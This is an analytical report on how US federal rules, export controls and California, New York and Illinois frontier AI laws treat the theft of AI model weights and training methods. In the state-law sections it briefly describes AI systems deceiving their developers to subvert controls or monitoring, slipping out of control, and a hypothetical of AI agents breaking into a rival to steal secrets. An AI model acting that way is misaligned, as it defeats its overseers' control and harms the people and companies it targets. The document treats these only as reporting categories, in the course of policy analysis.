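If the SEC will not rescind its cybersecurity rules, the associations want it to narrow the definition of an incident to match one that banking regulators use. An incident would then count only if it caused actual harm to a system or its information and also materially disrupted, or was reasonably likely to materially disrupt, the company's operations or business lines. That definition would still cover ransomware, which can shut a company down. But the theft of a design secret, such as a training method, would probably stop being reportable however much it was worth, because an intruder can quietly copy it without disrupting anything.

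Item 1.05 remains in force, and the SEC had not published a proposal to rescind it by early December 2026. The agency is still revising its disclosure rules in stages. Its November 13 proposal concerned executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), and would not change the cybersecurity rules.

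## Incident reporting for critical infrastructure under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in important industries to report serious cyber incidents confidentially to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The requirement begins when CISA's final rule takes effect. The White House was still reviewing that rule on November 10, 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). CISA's April 2024 proposal would probably apply to today's large frontier developers and would probably require them to report a theft of design secrets, but both conclusions depend on wording that the final rule may change.

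### Which companies must report

The Act applies only to entities in a critical infrastructure sector, and it lets CISA decide which of them must report. The proposed rule, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), takes its 16 sectors from a presidential directive, PPD-21. Information technology is one of them. The others are communications, financial services, energy, nuclear facilities and materials, dams, water and wastewater, transportation, chemicals, critical manufacturing, the defense industrial base, food and agriculture, healthcare and public health, emergency services, government facilities, and commercial facilities.

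A company in one of these sectors is a covered entity, meaning it must report, if it exceeds the Small Business Administration's limit for a small business in its industry, which is based on either number of employees or annual revenue. A company of any size is also covered if it meets certain sector criteria, such as running a hospital with at least 100 beds or a water system for more than 3,300 people. CISA estimated that about 316,000 entities would be covered.

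CISA thought the Act gave it little freedom over which incidents it could collect, so it deliberately covered a wide range of companies to get enough reports to spot trends and issue warnings.

The criteria for information technology matter most to AI developers. A company meets them if it does any of the following:

- knowingly provides or supports information technology for the federal government
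- has developed, and still sells, licenses or maintains, software with certain security-sensitive features, or software that depends directly on components with those features
- makes, sells or integrates components for operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment
- performs functions related to internet domain names

The security-sensitive features include running with elevated privileges, having direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources, and controlling access to data.

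### Whether a frontier developer is a covered entity

AI is not one of the 16 sectors. To be covered, a developer has to belong to one of them, most plausibly information technology. PPD-21 does not define what each sector contains, so CISA relies on plans that government and industry wrote together for each sector around 2015. CISA acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had updated them since. The plans predate the sale of large language models, so a developer has some room to argue that it is a research laboratory outside every sector.

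A company that sells software and online services to businesses has a weak argument that it falls outside every critical infrastructure sector. CISA wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of entities belong to at least one sector. Its examples of entities that generally don't are advertising firms, law firms, political parties, graphic design firms, think tanks and public interest groups.

Size is the easier test. Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion is far above any small-business limit. A young laboratory with few employees and little revenue might count as small, even if its research was valuable, and the rule would then cover it only if it met the sector criteria.

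A developer of any size that sells its models to a federal agency meets the first information technology criterion. The software criterion is more debatable. A coding agent that runs commands on a customer's machine probably has direct access to computing resources in the sense CISA meant, but a chatbot used through a web browser may not. The criterion also covers software that depends directly on a component with such access. Read literally, that includes a great deal of ordinary software, and a company could reasonably argue that CISA did not intend this.

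The Act requires CISA to consider what harm the compromise of an entity could do to national or economic security. As an example, CISA wrote in its commentary that an entity could be covered because it holds "sensitive intellectual property" whose compromise would have significant consequences, even if the theft would not help anyone disrupt infrastructure. This description fits frontier AI developers well and supports covering them. However, the passage only explains how CISA weighed the Act's factors, and holding valuable secrets is not itself one of the rule's criteria.

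Once a company is covered, it must report substantial incidents on any of its systems. A developer that qualifies because it sells a chatbot to one federal agency would have to report a substantial incident in its research division. The size of the parent company also matters less than under the SEC's rule, where the same theft can be material at Anthropic and immaterial at Alphabet. Under CISA's guidance, the relevant factors are the nature and extent of the loss, not its size relative to the company's revenue.

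### Whether theft without disruption is reportable

The proposed rule defines a cyber incident as an event that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the information on it. A company must report an incident only if it is substantial, meaning it leads to at least one of four results.

| Result of the incident | Quiet theft of design secrets |
|---|---|
| Substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or network | Probably qualifies, depending on what the thief took |
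| Serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operations | Does not qualify |
| Disruption of business or industrial operations, or of the delivery of goods or services | Does not qualify |
| Unauthorized access through a compromised cloud provider, other outside host or service provider, or supply chain | Qualifies if the thief got in this way |

Any one of the listed results is enough, so a theft can be reportable even if every service kept running. The rule's text does not define "substantial", but CISA says that whether a loss is substantial will likely depend on its type, volume, impact and duration.

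CISA's commentary gives good grounds for including design secrets. CISA adopts a standard definition of confidentiality that expressly covers protecting proprietary information. It says that a large data breach or other "meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically qualify, as would an outsider's persistent access to a company's systems. Its list of likely reportable incidents includes the intentional, unauthorized exfiltration of sensitive data, for example by downloading it to a flash drive or an online storage account. None of these passages is limited to personal data.

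The flash-drive example also covers employees. An engineer who copied training code to a personal account before joining a rival would probably trigger a report, but one who left with the same method memorized would not, as under the SEC's rule. Distillation is also unlikely to count, because the distiller collects answers that the developer's service was built to give. The case for reporting would be stronger if the distiller used a false identity to open the account.

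A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the rule refers to the confidentiality of a *system or network*, which remains mostly intact when only a few documents are copied. CISA's statement about meaningful exfiltration largely answers this argument, because it treats such a theft as evidence that the system lost its confidentiality.

The argument from volume is better, because CISA expects incidents that involve less data, less sensitive data or fewer affected people to be less likely to qualify. A training method may fit into a few sentences, and its theft may not directly affect any individual. Only its sensitivity favors qualifying, and CISA does not explain how to weigh one factor against another. The theft of source code or a large set of research documents would very likely still qualify. The theft of a single message might or might not, however valuable its contents.

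The company could also point out that the examples are not binding. CISA says they show relative likelihood and that each decision depends on the facts of the case. It does encourage an unsure company to report or to call and ask.

Thefts through a supplier are treated more strictly, because the fourth result does not require the loss to be substantial. Congress was reacting to attacks such as the one on SolarWinds, in which a tampered software update let hackers into many organizations. CISA wants to see how far such an attack has spread even if each victim lost little. Oddly, this means that the 2026 theft of credentials from OpenAI's repositories, which began with a supply chain attack, would be more clearly reportable than the direct theft of a valuable training method.

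Neither the Act nor the proposed rule requires companies to report near misses, such as blocked phishing messages, failed attempts to get in, and malicious software that antivirus tools quarantine before it runs. A model definition from the Department of Homeland Security would have included incidents still under investigation that could reasonably lead to harm. CISA did not adopt that part because it reads the Act as requiring one of the listed results to have occurred. Loss of confidentiality is one of those results, so a theft from a developer could be reportable even if no rival had used the stolen material.

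### The two reporting clocks

A company must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. If the company reasonably believes that the loss happened, it only needs to suspect that someone acted without authority. Executives have less control over this deadline than over the SEC's, which runs from when the company itself decides the incident is material.

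A company that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was not substantial. The rule's definition of a ransomware attack includes using malicious code to compromise the confidentiality of data for extortion. A developer that paid hackers not to publish stolen research would therefore probably have to report the payment, even if the hackers never locked it out of its files.

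After a first report, the company must promptly send CISA any substantial new information until it tells the agency that it has resolved the incident.

### Applying the proposed rule to the 2023 breach

OpenAI had no duty to tell CISA about the early 2023 theft from its staff forum, and it would have none today because the CIRCIA rule is still only proposed. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, according to Mascellino.

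It is less certain that OpenAI would have been a covered entity. It had released ChatGPT only a few months earlier, and the Small Business Administration averages revenue over several years, so OpenAI may still have counted as a small business. It would have been covered at any size if it knowingly provided its technology to a federal agency or if its software met the other information technology criterion. Today OpenAI almost certainly exceeds the size limit.

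The theft itself would probably have qualified, because copying technical discussions from a staff forum closely resembles CISA's example of exfiltrating sensitive data. OpenAI could have replied that the intruder took conversations and no source code. Much would depend on how many discussions the intruder copied and how long the access lasted, both of which remain unknown. If the intruder had access for weeks, that alone would typically have qualified.

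The executives' reasons for silence would not have excused the company from reporting. The rule covers more than information about customers or partners. It applies whether the attacker is a government or a private individual, and a company must give CISA any identifying information it has about the people it reasonably believes responsible. The executives plainly believed that a theft had occurred by the time they met with staff in April 2023 and told them, so the report would have been due no later than three days after that meeting, and probably much earlier.

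### What CISA receives and what it may do with it

A report must describe the affected systems, the dates, the attacker's methods, the vulnerabilities involved and the categories of information taken. It must also include what CISA needs to assess any known effect on national security. Nothing in this list requires a developer to describe a stolen training method, and it could identify the category as proprietary research on model training. The developer must keep its logs, forensic reports and records of the stolen files for at least two years after its last required report. The duty to keep records applies only to incidents that meet the rule's threshold, so a company that wrongly decides an incident was not substantial may have no record for CISA to check.

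CISA does not publish the reports, but it can use them to warn other possible targets. It must anonymize the victim's contact details before it shares a report outside the federal government, so other developers could learn an intruder's methods without learning which company had lost its secrets. That depends on CISA having enough staff to analyze the reports. In September 2026 the agency still had hundreds of critical vacancies, which it was about to fill, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

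The proposed rule gives companies several protections:

- Reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and from similar state, local and tribal laws.
- A company that submits a report does not give up trade secret protection or legal privilege.
- Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report, and neither the report nor documents created solely to prepare it can be used as evidence or obtained in litigation.
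- Government bodies generally cannot use information obtained solely from a report to regulate the company.

These protections cover the report but not the underlying facts. A shareholder who learned of the theft elsewhere could still sue over it and seek the company's ordinary security logs. A regulator could act on the same information if it came from another source. The government may also use a report to investigate or prosecute espionage and trade secret theft, which the developer, as the victim, would usually welcome. The protections would also be relevant if legislators chose CISA to receive reports under a separate rule for frontier developers.

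If CISA has reason to believe a company failed to report, it can request information and, at least 72 hours later, issue a subpoena. Press coverage can be reason enough, so the July 2024 New York Times article would have allowed CISA to question OpenAI, though more than a year after the theft. The Attorney General can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and the court can punish a refusal as contempt. CISA can also refer a company for possible exclusion from federal contracts. The proposed rule sets no fine for missing a report, but information that CISA obtains by subpoena loses the protections above, which gives companies a reason to report on time.

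### The delayed final rule and requests to narrow it

The Act gave CISA 18 months from the proposed rule to issue a final one, and CISA missed that deadline in October 2025. By July 2026 it expected to publish the rule in September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), which also mentioned delays from a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* described that review as a last chance for companies to press for changes. By early December 2026, there was no public report that the government had published the final rule.

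Many commenters on the proposed rule wanted it to apply more narrowly, impose less work and fit better with other federal reporting rules. Some earlier commenters had wanted the duty to apply only to critical infrastructure or part of it, and others had wanted companies to report only incidents that affected critical systems. CISA rejected both requests in 2024, arguing that Congress had chosen broader language and that a narrow rule would leave it with too few reports.

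CISA's town halls in June 2026 drew attention to duplicate reporting. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account of the town halls and a related panel at the Government Accountability Office by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes utilities that may have to report one incident to several agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. The government appears to have listened, since the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). His comment doesn't indicate whether CISA has also narrowed the definitions that matter to AI developers.

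The table shows how different changes would affect a large developer that sells to the federal government. The first two are the limits commenters requested, and the others are further ways CISA could reduce the number of reports.

| Change to the proposed rule | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|
| Cover only owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Probably no duty to report, unless the government treats the developer's models or data centers as vital to the country |
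| Count only incidents that affect critical systems | A theft from a staff forum probably stops being reportable, while a theft from a training system may still count |
| Remove the size test but keep the sector criteria | No change, because of the federal sales |
| Count only incidents that disrupt operations | Quiet theft of design secrets stops being reportable |
| Accept more reports made to other federal agencies | Little change, unless another agency already requires a similar report |

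CISA believes it can raise the threshold for a substantial incident but cannot lower it below the minimum in the Act. It could therefore exclude many thefts of design secrets from the final rule without asking Congress. Excluding every theft that causes no disruption would be harder to defend, because the Act lists substantial loss of confidentiality separately from disruption.

The proposed rule's exception for duplicate reports would do little for most AI developers. A report to another body can replace a report to CISA only if that body is a federal agency with which CISA has a formal agreement. A developer that had already reported a theft to a state under a frontier AI law would still have to report it to CISA.

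## Incident reporting by defense contractors

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) already have to report cyber incidents to it within 72 hours. This duty usually comes from a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which covers the government's information and the computer systems that hold it. The clause therefore usually doesn't cover a training method that a developer invented with its own money and keeps on a separate corporate network. Companies with security clearances must also tell the FBI about possible espionage, which can include the theft of design secrets.

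### What the clause requires

The current text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), depends on four definitions.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Covered defense information | Unclassified information that the government restricts by law or policy, and that either came from the department for the contract or supports the contractor's work on it |
| Covered contractor information system | An unclassified system, owned or operated by or for a contractor, that processes, stores or transmits covered defense information |
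| Compromise | Disclosure to unauthorized people, or a violation of a system's security policy in which disclosure, copying, alteration or loss "may have occurred" |
| Cyber incident | Actions taken through computer networks that result in a compromise, or in an actual or potentially adverse effect on a system or the information on it |

A contractor must report a cyber incident that affects a covered system or the covered defense information on it. This is a lower threshold than the SEC's materiality test or the "substantial" loss in CISA's proposed rule, since a potentially adverse effect is enough. An incident can also be reportable because it affected the system, even if the thief took no defense information. (The clause separately covers incidents that affect "operationally critical support", mostly military transport and logistics, which few AI developers provide.)

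The 72 hours start when the contractor discovers the incident. The contractor files the report through a department website, which requires a government-approved digital credential. It must look for evidence that the intruder compromised covered defense information, including on other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached. It must also keep complete copies of all known affected systems, along with relevant network monitoring data, for at least 90 days after the report. The department can ask for these copies and for access to equipment.

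The report is confidential, but its protections are weaker than those in CISA's proposal. The department must protect a contractor's trade secrets from unauthorized release. It may share information with counterintelligence and law enforcement investigators, and with other defense contractors for security purposes. The report itself counts as information created for the department, which can use it for any lawful government purpose. Under the department's instructions to its contracting officers, also titled *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a report is not by itself evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate.

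The same instructions tell officers to omit the clause from contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items, which are products that a company sells widely and supplies to the government unchanged. Contracts for other commercial products and services include the clause. Federal purchasing rules define off-the-shelf items as items of supply, so it is debatable whether a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers counts as one. A model that a developer adapts for the military would not count, and a contract that combines custom work with a standard product is not "solely" for off-the-shelf items.

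In July, the department decided to suspend the next phase of a related program, its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors (Department of War, 2026), but it left the clause's security requirements in place.

### Why design secrets usually fall outside the clause

A training method can easily look like the clause's "technical information," which includes research data, data sets and source code, but it usually has no connection to the government. According to the Federal Register (2016) notice, the department's revised definition of covered defense information matched the government-wide rule on controlled unclassified information. That rule excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was created for one.

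The harder case is a private method that a developer uses to adapt a model for the department. The clause covers information that a contractor "used" in support of a contract, as well as information it developed for one, but only if the information belongs to a category that the government restricts. A method that the company develops under the contract, for a military purpose and subject to limits on distribution, probably meets that condition, while one it invented earlier for its commercial models probably does not.

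A corporate system can come under the clause through an employee's carelessness. If an engineer pastes a paragraph of restricted military specifications into a staff forum, the forum becomes a covered system because it stores covered defense information. A later break-in could be reportable even if the intruder wanted only the discussions of model training.

### The same theft from two systems

Suppose a developer's contract to adapt a model for planning military supply routes includes the clause. An intruder copies a ten-page description of a training method that the company developed earlier at its own expense. The security team discovers the theft at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027.

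| | Copied from the corporate forum | Copied from the contract system |
|---|---|---|
| Other contents of the system | Research discussions only | Supply data that the department marked as restricted |
| Covered system? | No | Yes |
| Report to the department | Voluntary | Due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |
| Images of affected systems | No duty under the clause | Keep until at least June 2, if the company reports on March 4 |

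The thief has the same ten pages in both cases, but in the second case the developer must report even if the thief ignored the supply data. The department might still learn little about the training method, because the clause directs the company's review toward covered defense information. The department's investigators could find the stolen description in the preserved images, but only if they asked for the images.

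The forum theft would become reportable if the intruder found a password in the discussions and used it to enter the contract system. A developer therefore has to establish where an intruder went before concluding that the clause does not apply. Keeping the two networks properly separate is good security and makes this easier. It also means the developer will rarely have to tell the department about a theft from its research staff.

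OpenAI's 2023 breach resembles the forum case. The company is not known to have held covered defense information at the time, and it received its Pentagon award more than two years later.

### The Pentagon's agreements with AI developers

The department's AI office awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025. A month later it made awards of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI (Breaking Defense, 2025). At least two of the four were "other transaction" agreements, which let the department pay for prototypes outside its ordinary purchasing rules. The Department of War's award notice describes OpenAI's agreement this way, and Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype agreement of the same kind. Google's announcement (Kelly, 2025) called the company's award a "$200 million-ceiling contract" without specifying the form. Google's and xAI's awards probably took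 the same form, since the same office made all four for similar work.

The $200 million is a maximum, and the department committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award. A procurement record on HigherGov shows that the department has since extended the agreement to June 2027.

Other transaction agreements need not contain DFARS 252.204-7012, because the purchasing rules do not govern them. A separate regulation, 32 CFR 236.4, mostly closes this gap. eCFR's *Mandatory cyber incident reporting procedures* reproduces the regulation, which requires an identical reporting duty in "all forms of agreements" and lists other transaction agreements as an example. The requirement again applies only when covered defense information is on the contractor's systems or the contractor provides operationally critical support.

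If an agreement's terms conflict with the regulation, the agreement prevails as long as the law allowed those terms. OpenAI's award notice lists the work's value, purpose and expected completion date but no security terms, so an outsider cannot tell what OpenAI agreed to report. A developer may also be able to do all its prototype work on government systems. If it held no covered defense information of its own, it would probably have nothing to report under this rule.

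A developer can also take on the duty without contracting with the department directly. A contractor must pass the clause on to any subcontractor whose work involves covered defense information, and the subcontractor then reports incidents directly to the department. This could apply to a developer that supplies its models through a cloud company.

Developers can also gain or lose these reporting duties as their contracts change. Fortune (2026) reported that a dispute between Anthropic and the department ended in February 2026 with the apparent cancellation of Anthropic's federal contracts, while OpenAI announced a new agreement. A developer that loses its defense work and no longer holds the department's information is no longer covered by this reporting system, even if its models are valuable to a foreign government.

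### Cleared contractors and the FBI

Companies that the government has cleared to handle classified information must also report any loss or suspected compromise of that information to the agency that oversees their clearance, under 32 CFR 117.8 (eCFR, *Reporting requirements*). Defense contractors must immediately report a cyber incident on a system approved for classified work. For unclassified systems, the regulation refers them to their contracts.

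A cleared contractor also has a much broader duty to promptly send the nearest FBI field office a written report of any information about "actual, probable, or possible espionage" at any of its locations. The duty is not limited to classified information and, under the regulation, can include activity on unclassified systems. If a cleared developer suspected that a foreign government had copied a training method from its staff forum, it would probably have to tell the FBI, even though DFARS 252.204-7012 would not require a report.

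This duty does not depend on a computer intrusion either. It would cover a case in which a foreign intelligence service recruited an engineer to pass on a memorized training method, which both the SEC's rule and CISA's proposal leave out.

But 32 CFR 117.8 does not define espionage, and the company makes the first judgment about whether an incident qualifies. A cleared company that believed its intruder was a private individual, as OpenAI did in 2023, might decide that it had nothing to report. That decision is risky if the company has not identified the intruder, because the rule covers "possible" espionage. The rule's deadline, "promptly", is also much vaguer than 72 hours.

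If a developer holds its clearance through a subsidiary, the contractor's "locations" may not include the parent company's research offices, where the design secrets are most likely to be. The department made its 2025 award to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC.

The duty is becoming more relevant as developers take on classified work. OpenAI has a Pentagon contract to provide models for classified operations, according to a news report that LexisNexis republished. At least part of the company therefore almost certainly holds a clearance.

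### Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, enacted on December 18, 2025, requires the department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires. These standards would cover design secrets directly. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* calls the requirement "an important first".

The section defines the protected technology as an acquired AI system and all the components involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, model weights, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms used to develop such system". The definition does not depend on who paid for a method or which network holds it, so the ten pages in the example above would qualify if the developer had used the method to build the model the department acquired. A method intended for the developer's next model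 would not qualify until the department acquired that model.

The requirements would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under a "contract or other agreement", so they would also cover other transaction agreements. The strictest requirements would have to provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

Section 1513 does not itself create a duty to report theft. It requires the framework to cover "incident reporting procedures" and the risk of theft of AI systems or data, but it doesn't specify which incidents must be reported, how soon, or to whom. The department could satisfy it with procedures that deal mainly with its own systems. The framework also won't bind any company until the department amends its purchasing rules or takes similar action. Congress set no deadline for that and asked only for a progress update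 within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. Any duty for developers under section 1513 would therefore appear in a new purchasing rule or contract term.

Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. A reporting requirement should do fairly well by that measure, because filing a report after a theft delays research much less than moving the research to systems with near-classified protection.

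The House Armed Services Committee's proposed *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in its May 2026 subcommittee text, would create a department-wide program for reporting AI incidents, but it defines "incident" differently. An incident would be an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, exceeds its approved limits, performs much worse than it should, or could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The definition would not cover someone copying the system or its design.

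### The export controls on Anthropic's models

For less than three weeks in 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, under export-control law. Its June 12 letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring the models, including to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy them, Dawn reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

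The reported terms of that letter covered export licenses and penalties for exporting without one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) mentions no duty to report theft. The restriction applied to the models, so it did not address theft of a training method.

Anthropic accepted something closer to a reporting duty when the department withdrew the controls on June 30. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed "to inform the US government of any malicious activity", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Read literally, that covers an intruder who steals weights or design secrets, but the context suggests a narrower meaning. The dispute had concerned ways of bypassing the models' safeguards, and Anthropic described its plans as "information sharing on jailbreaks and misuse", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export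 restrictions*.

The commitment binds only Anthropic, and the published accounts give no deadline and no definition of malicious activity. But Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The requirement previously led Anthropic to withdraw both models worldwide, so the company has a strong commercial reason to report a theft even if it is unsure whether the commitment covers it.

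## Frontier AI laws in force in US states and the European Union

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Under all three state laws, a developer must report a theft of model weights only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result, and none of the laws mentions design secrets. In the EU, developers that have signed the Code of Practice probably have to report a theft of weights even if it hurts nobody, and the Code's wording could also cover some thefts of design secrets.

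### Critical safety incidents under the three state laws

The state laws call a reportable event a critical safety incident. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds:

1. unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
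3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

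All three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The laws differ in their deadlines, recipients and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
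| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. The Illinois terms come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version one chamber sent to the other. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the final Act on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

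All three laws also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This duty does not apply when a thief is about to use stolen weights in an attack but nobody has been hurt yet, because the theft is not then a critical safety incident.

The duty to report covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The penalty clause quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lets California fine only "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The New York and Illinois texts have the same limit, so a smaller laboratory that ignored the duty would not face these fines. The amounts are trivial for the largest companies, since $1 million is about eight minutes of sales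 at Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The reports are confidential, and all three states exempt them from public-records laws. California accepts them through a secure portal (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). A developer must give little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. State officials may share reports with other parts of government, and legislators will receive annual summaries that do not identify companies.

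Each state can let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. CIRCIA probably would not qualify, because Congress wrote it for cyber incidents in general.

### Thefts that injure nobody

Suppose a developer discovers on March 1, 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. In September someone uses the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Investigators trace the attack to the stolen model and tell the developer on October 1. New York and Illinois then require a report by October 4, and California by October 16. The developer had no duty under these laws to tell any of the three states during the previous 214 days, when a warning would have been most useful.

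Even this late report depends on someone linking the attack to the stolen model. The developer cannot monitor a stolen copy, so investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. If the attack had cost the hospital $50 million but injured nobody, the theft would not be reportable.

Design secrets are even further outside the definition of a critical safety incident, because the laws' definition of a model weight excludes source code, research documents and descriptions of training methods. The 2023 theft from OpenAI's staff forum would therefore not have qualified, even if it had led to an injury. The laws might not have covered OpenAI then, because outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

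One unusual exception is theft by a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, which the laws include in their definition of catastrophic risk. The laws also count intangible property, so if one developer's AI agents broke into a rival on their own initiative and stole trade secrets, a loss above $1 billion could count as harm from a catastrophic risk. A fall in the rival's share price would not count toward that figure, because the laws exclude lost equity value. The duty to report would most naturally fall on the developer whose agents stole the secrets, not on the victim.

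A state could also learn of a theft, or punish a developer for hiding one, in less direct ways:

- Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a state can fine them for not following it. A developer that promised in its framework to tell the government about any theft of weights or design secrets would have to keep that promise. But the laws require frameworks to cover the security of unreleased weights and do not require them to cover design secrets.
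- Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Silence about a theft is probably not a statement, but a public claim that nobody had ever stolen the company's weights would be.
- California protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee might reasonably think that a concealed theft of weights creates such a danger. That would be much harder to argue for a stolen training method.

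### How the harm condition arrived

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It would have required developers to report any theft, unauthorized access or escape of model weights that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm," even if no one had been hurt. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack or crime, or something comparably grave. Developers would have had 72 hours to notify the state Attorney General after learning of an incident or having facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

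Applying that test would have required some judgment. If a developer's own evaluations showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could hardly deny that the theft of its weights raised the risk. It would have a much stronger case for not reporting the theft of an old model no more capable than those anyone can download for free. SB 1047 didn't name design secrets, but it did include "the critical failure of technical or administrative controls," which might have covered a break-in that exposed training methods if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

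Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people used them. He did not criticize the incident-reporting clause in the quoted passages. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action."

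SB 53 followed in 2025, and its early versions were broader than the law Newsom signed. The committee's analysis, prepared for a hearing on September 11, lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns." One was to reduce certain categories of critical safety incidents "to those that actually result in harm." Others raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits. The analysis does not specify which incident categories changed, but the theft of weights is very likely one of them, because the law's definition of that category requires harm.

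The analysis also gives no reason for this change beyond the general one. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes a letter from three trade groups, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, that $1 million was too much for a paperwork error, and that companies should have 60 days to correct violations. They also worried that hackers or foreign adversaries might obtain the sensitive information the state would collect. In the quoted passages, the groups do not argue that a theft of weights should be reportable only if it injures someone.

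Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover model theft even when it causes no harm, and some federal bills would do this. They argue that if companies report only massive damage or deaths, the government will learn little it doesn't already know. One argument for requiring an injury is that an injury is easier to establish than an increase in risk, so a developer can tell more easily whether it has to report. Another is that the state would have fewer sensitive reports to protect. But thefts of a frontier model's weights should be rare, so a rule that covered all of them would produce few reports. A developer can also establish that someone copied its weights more easily than that the copy later contributed to an injury.

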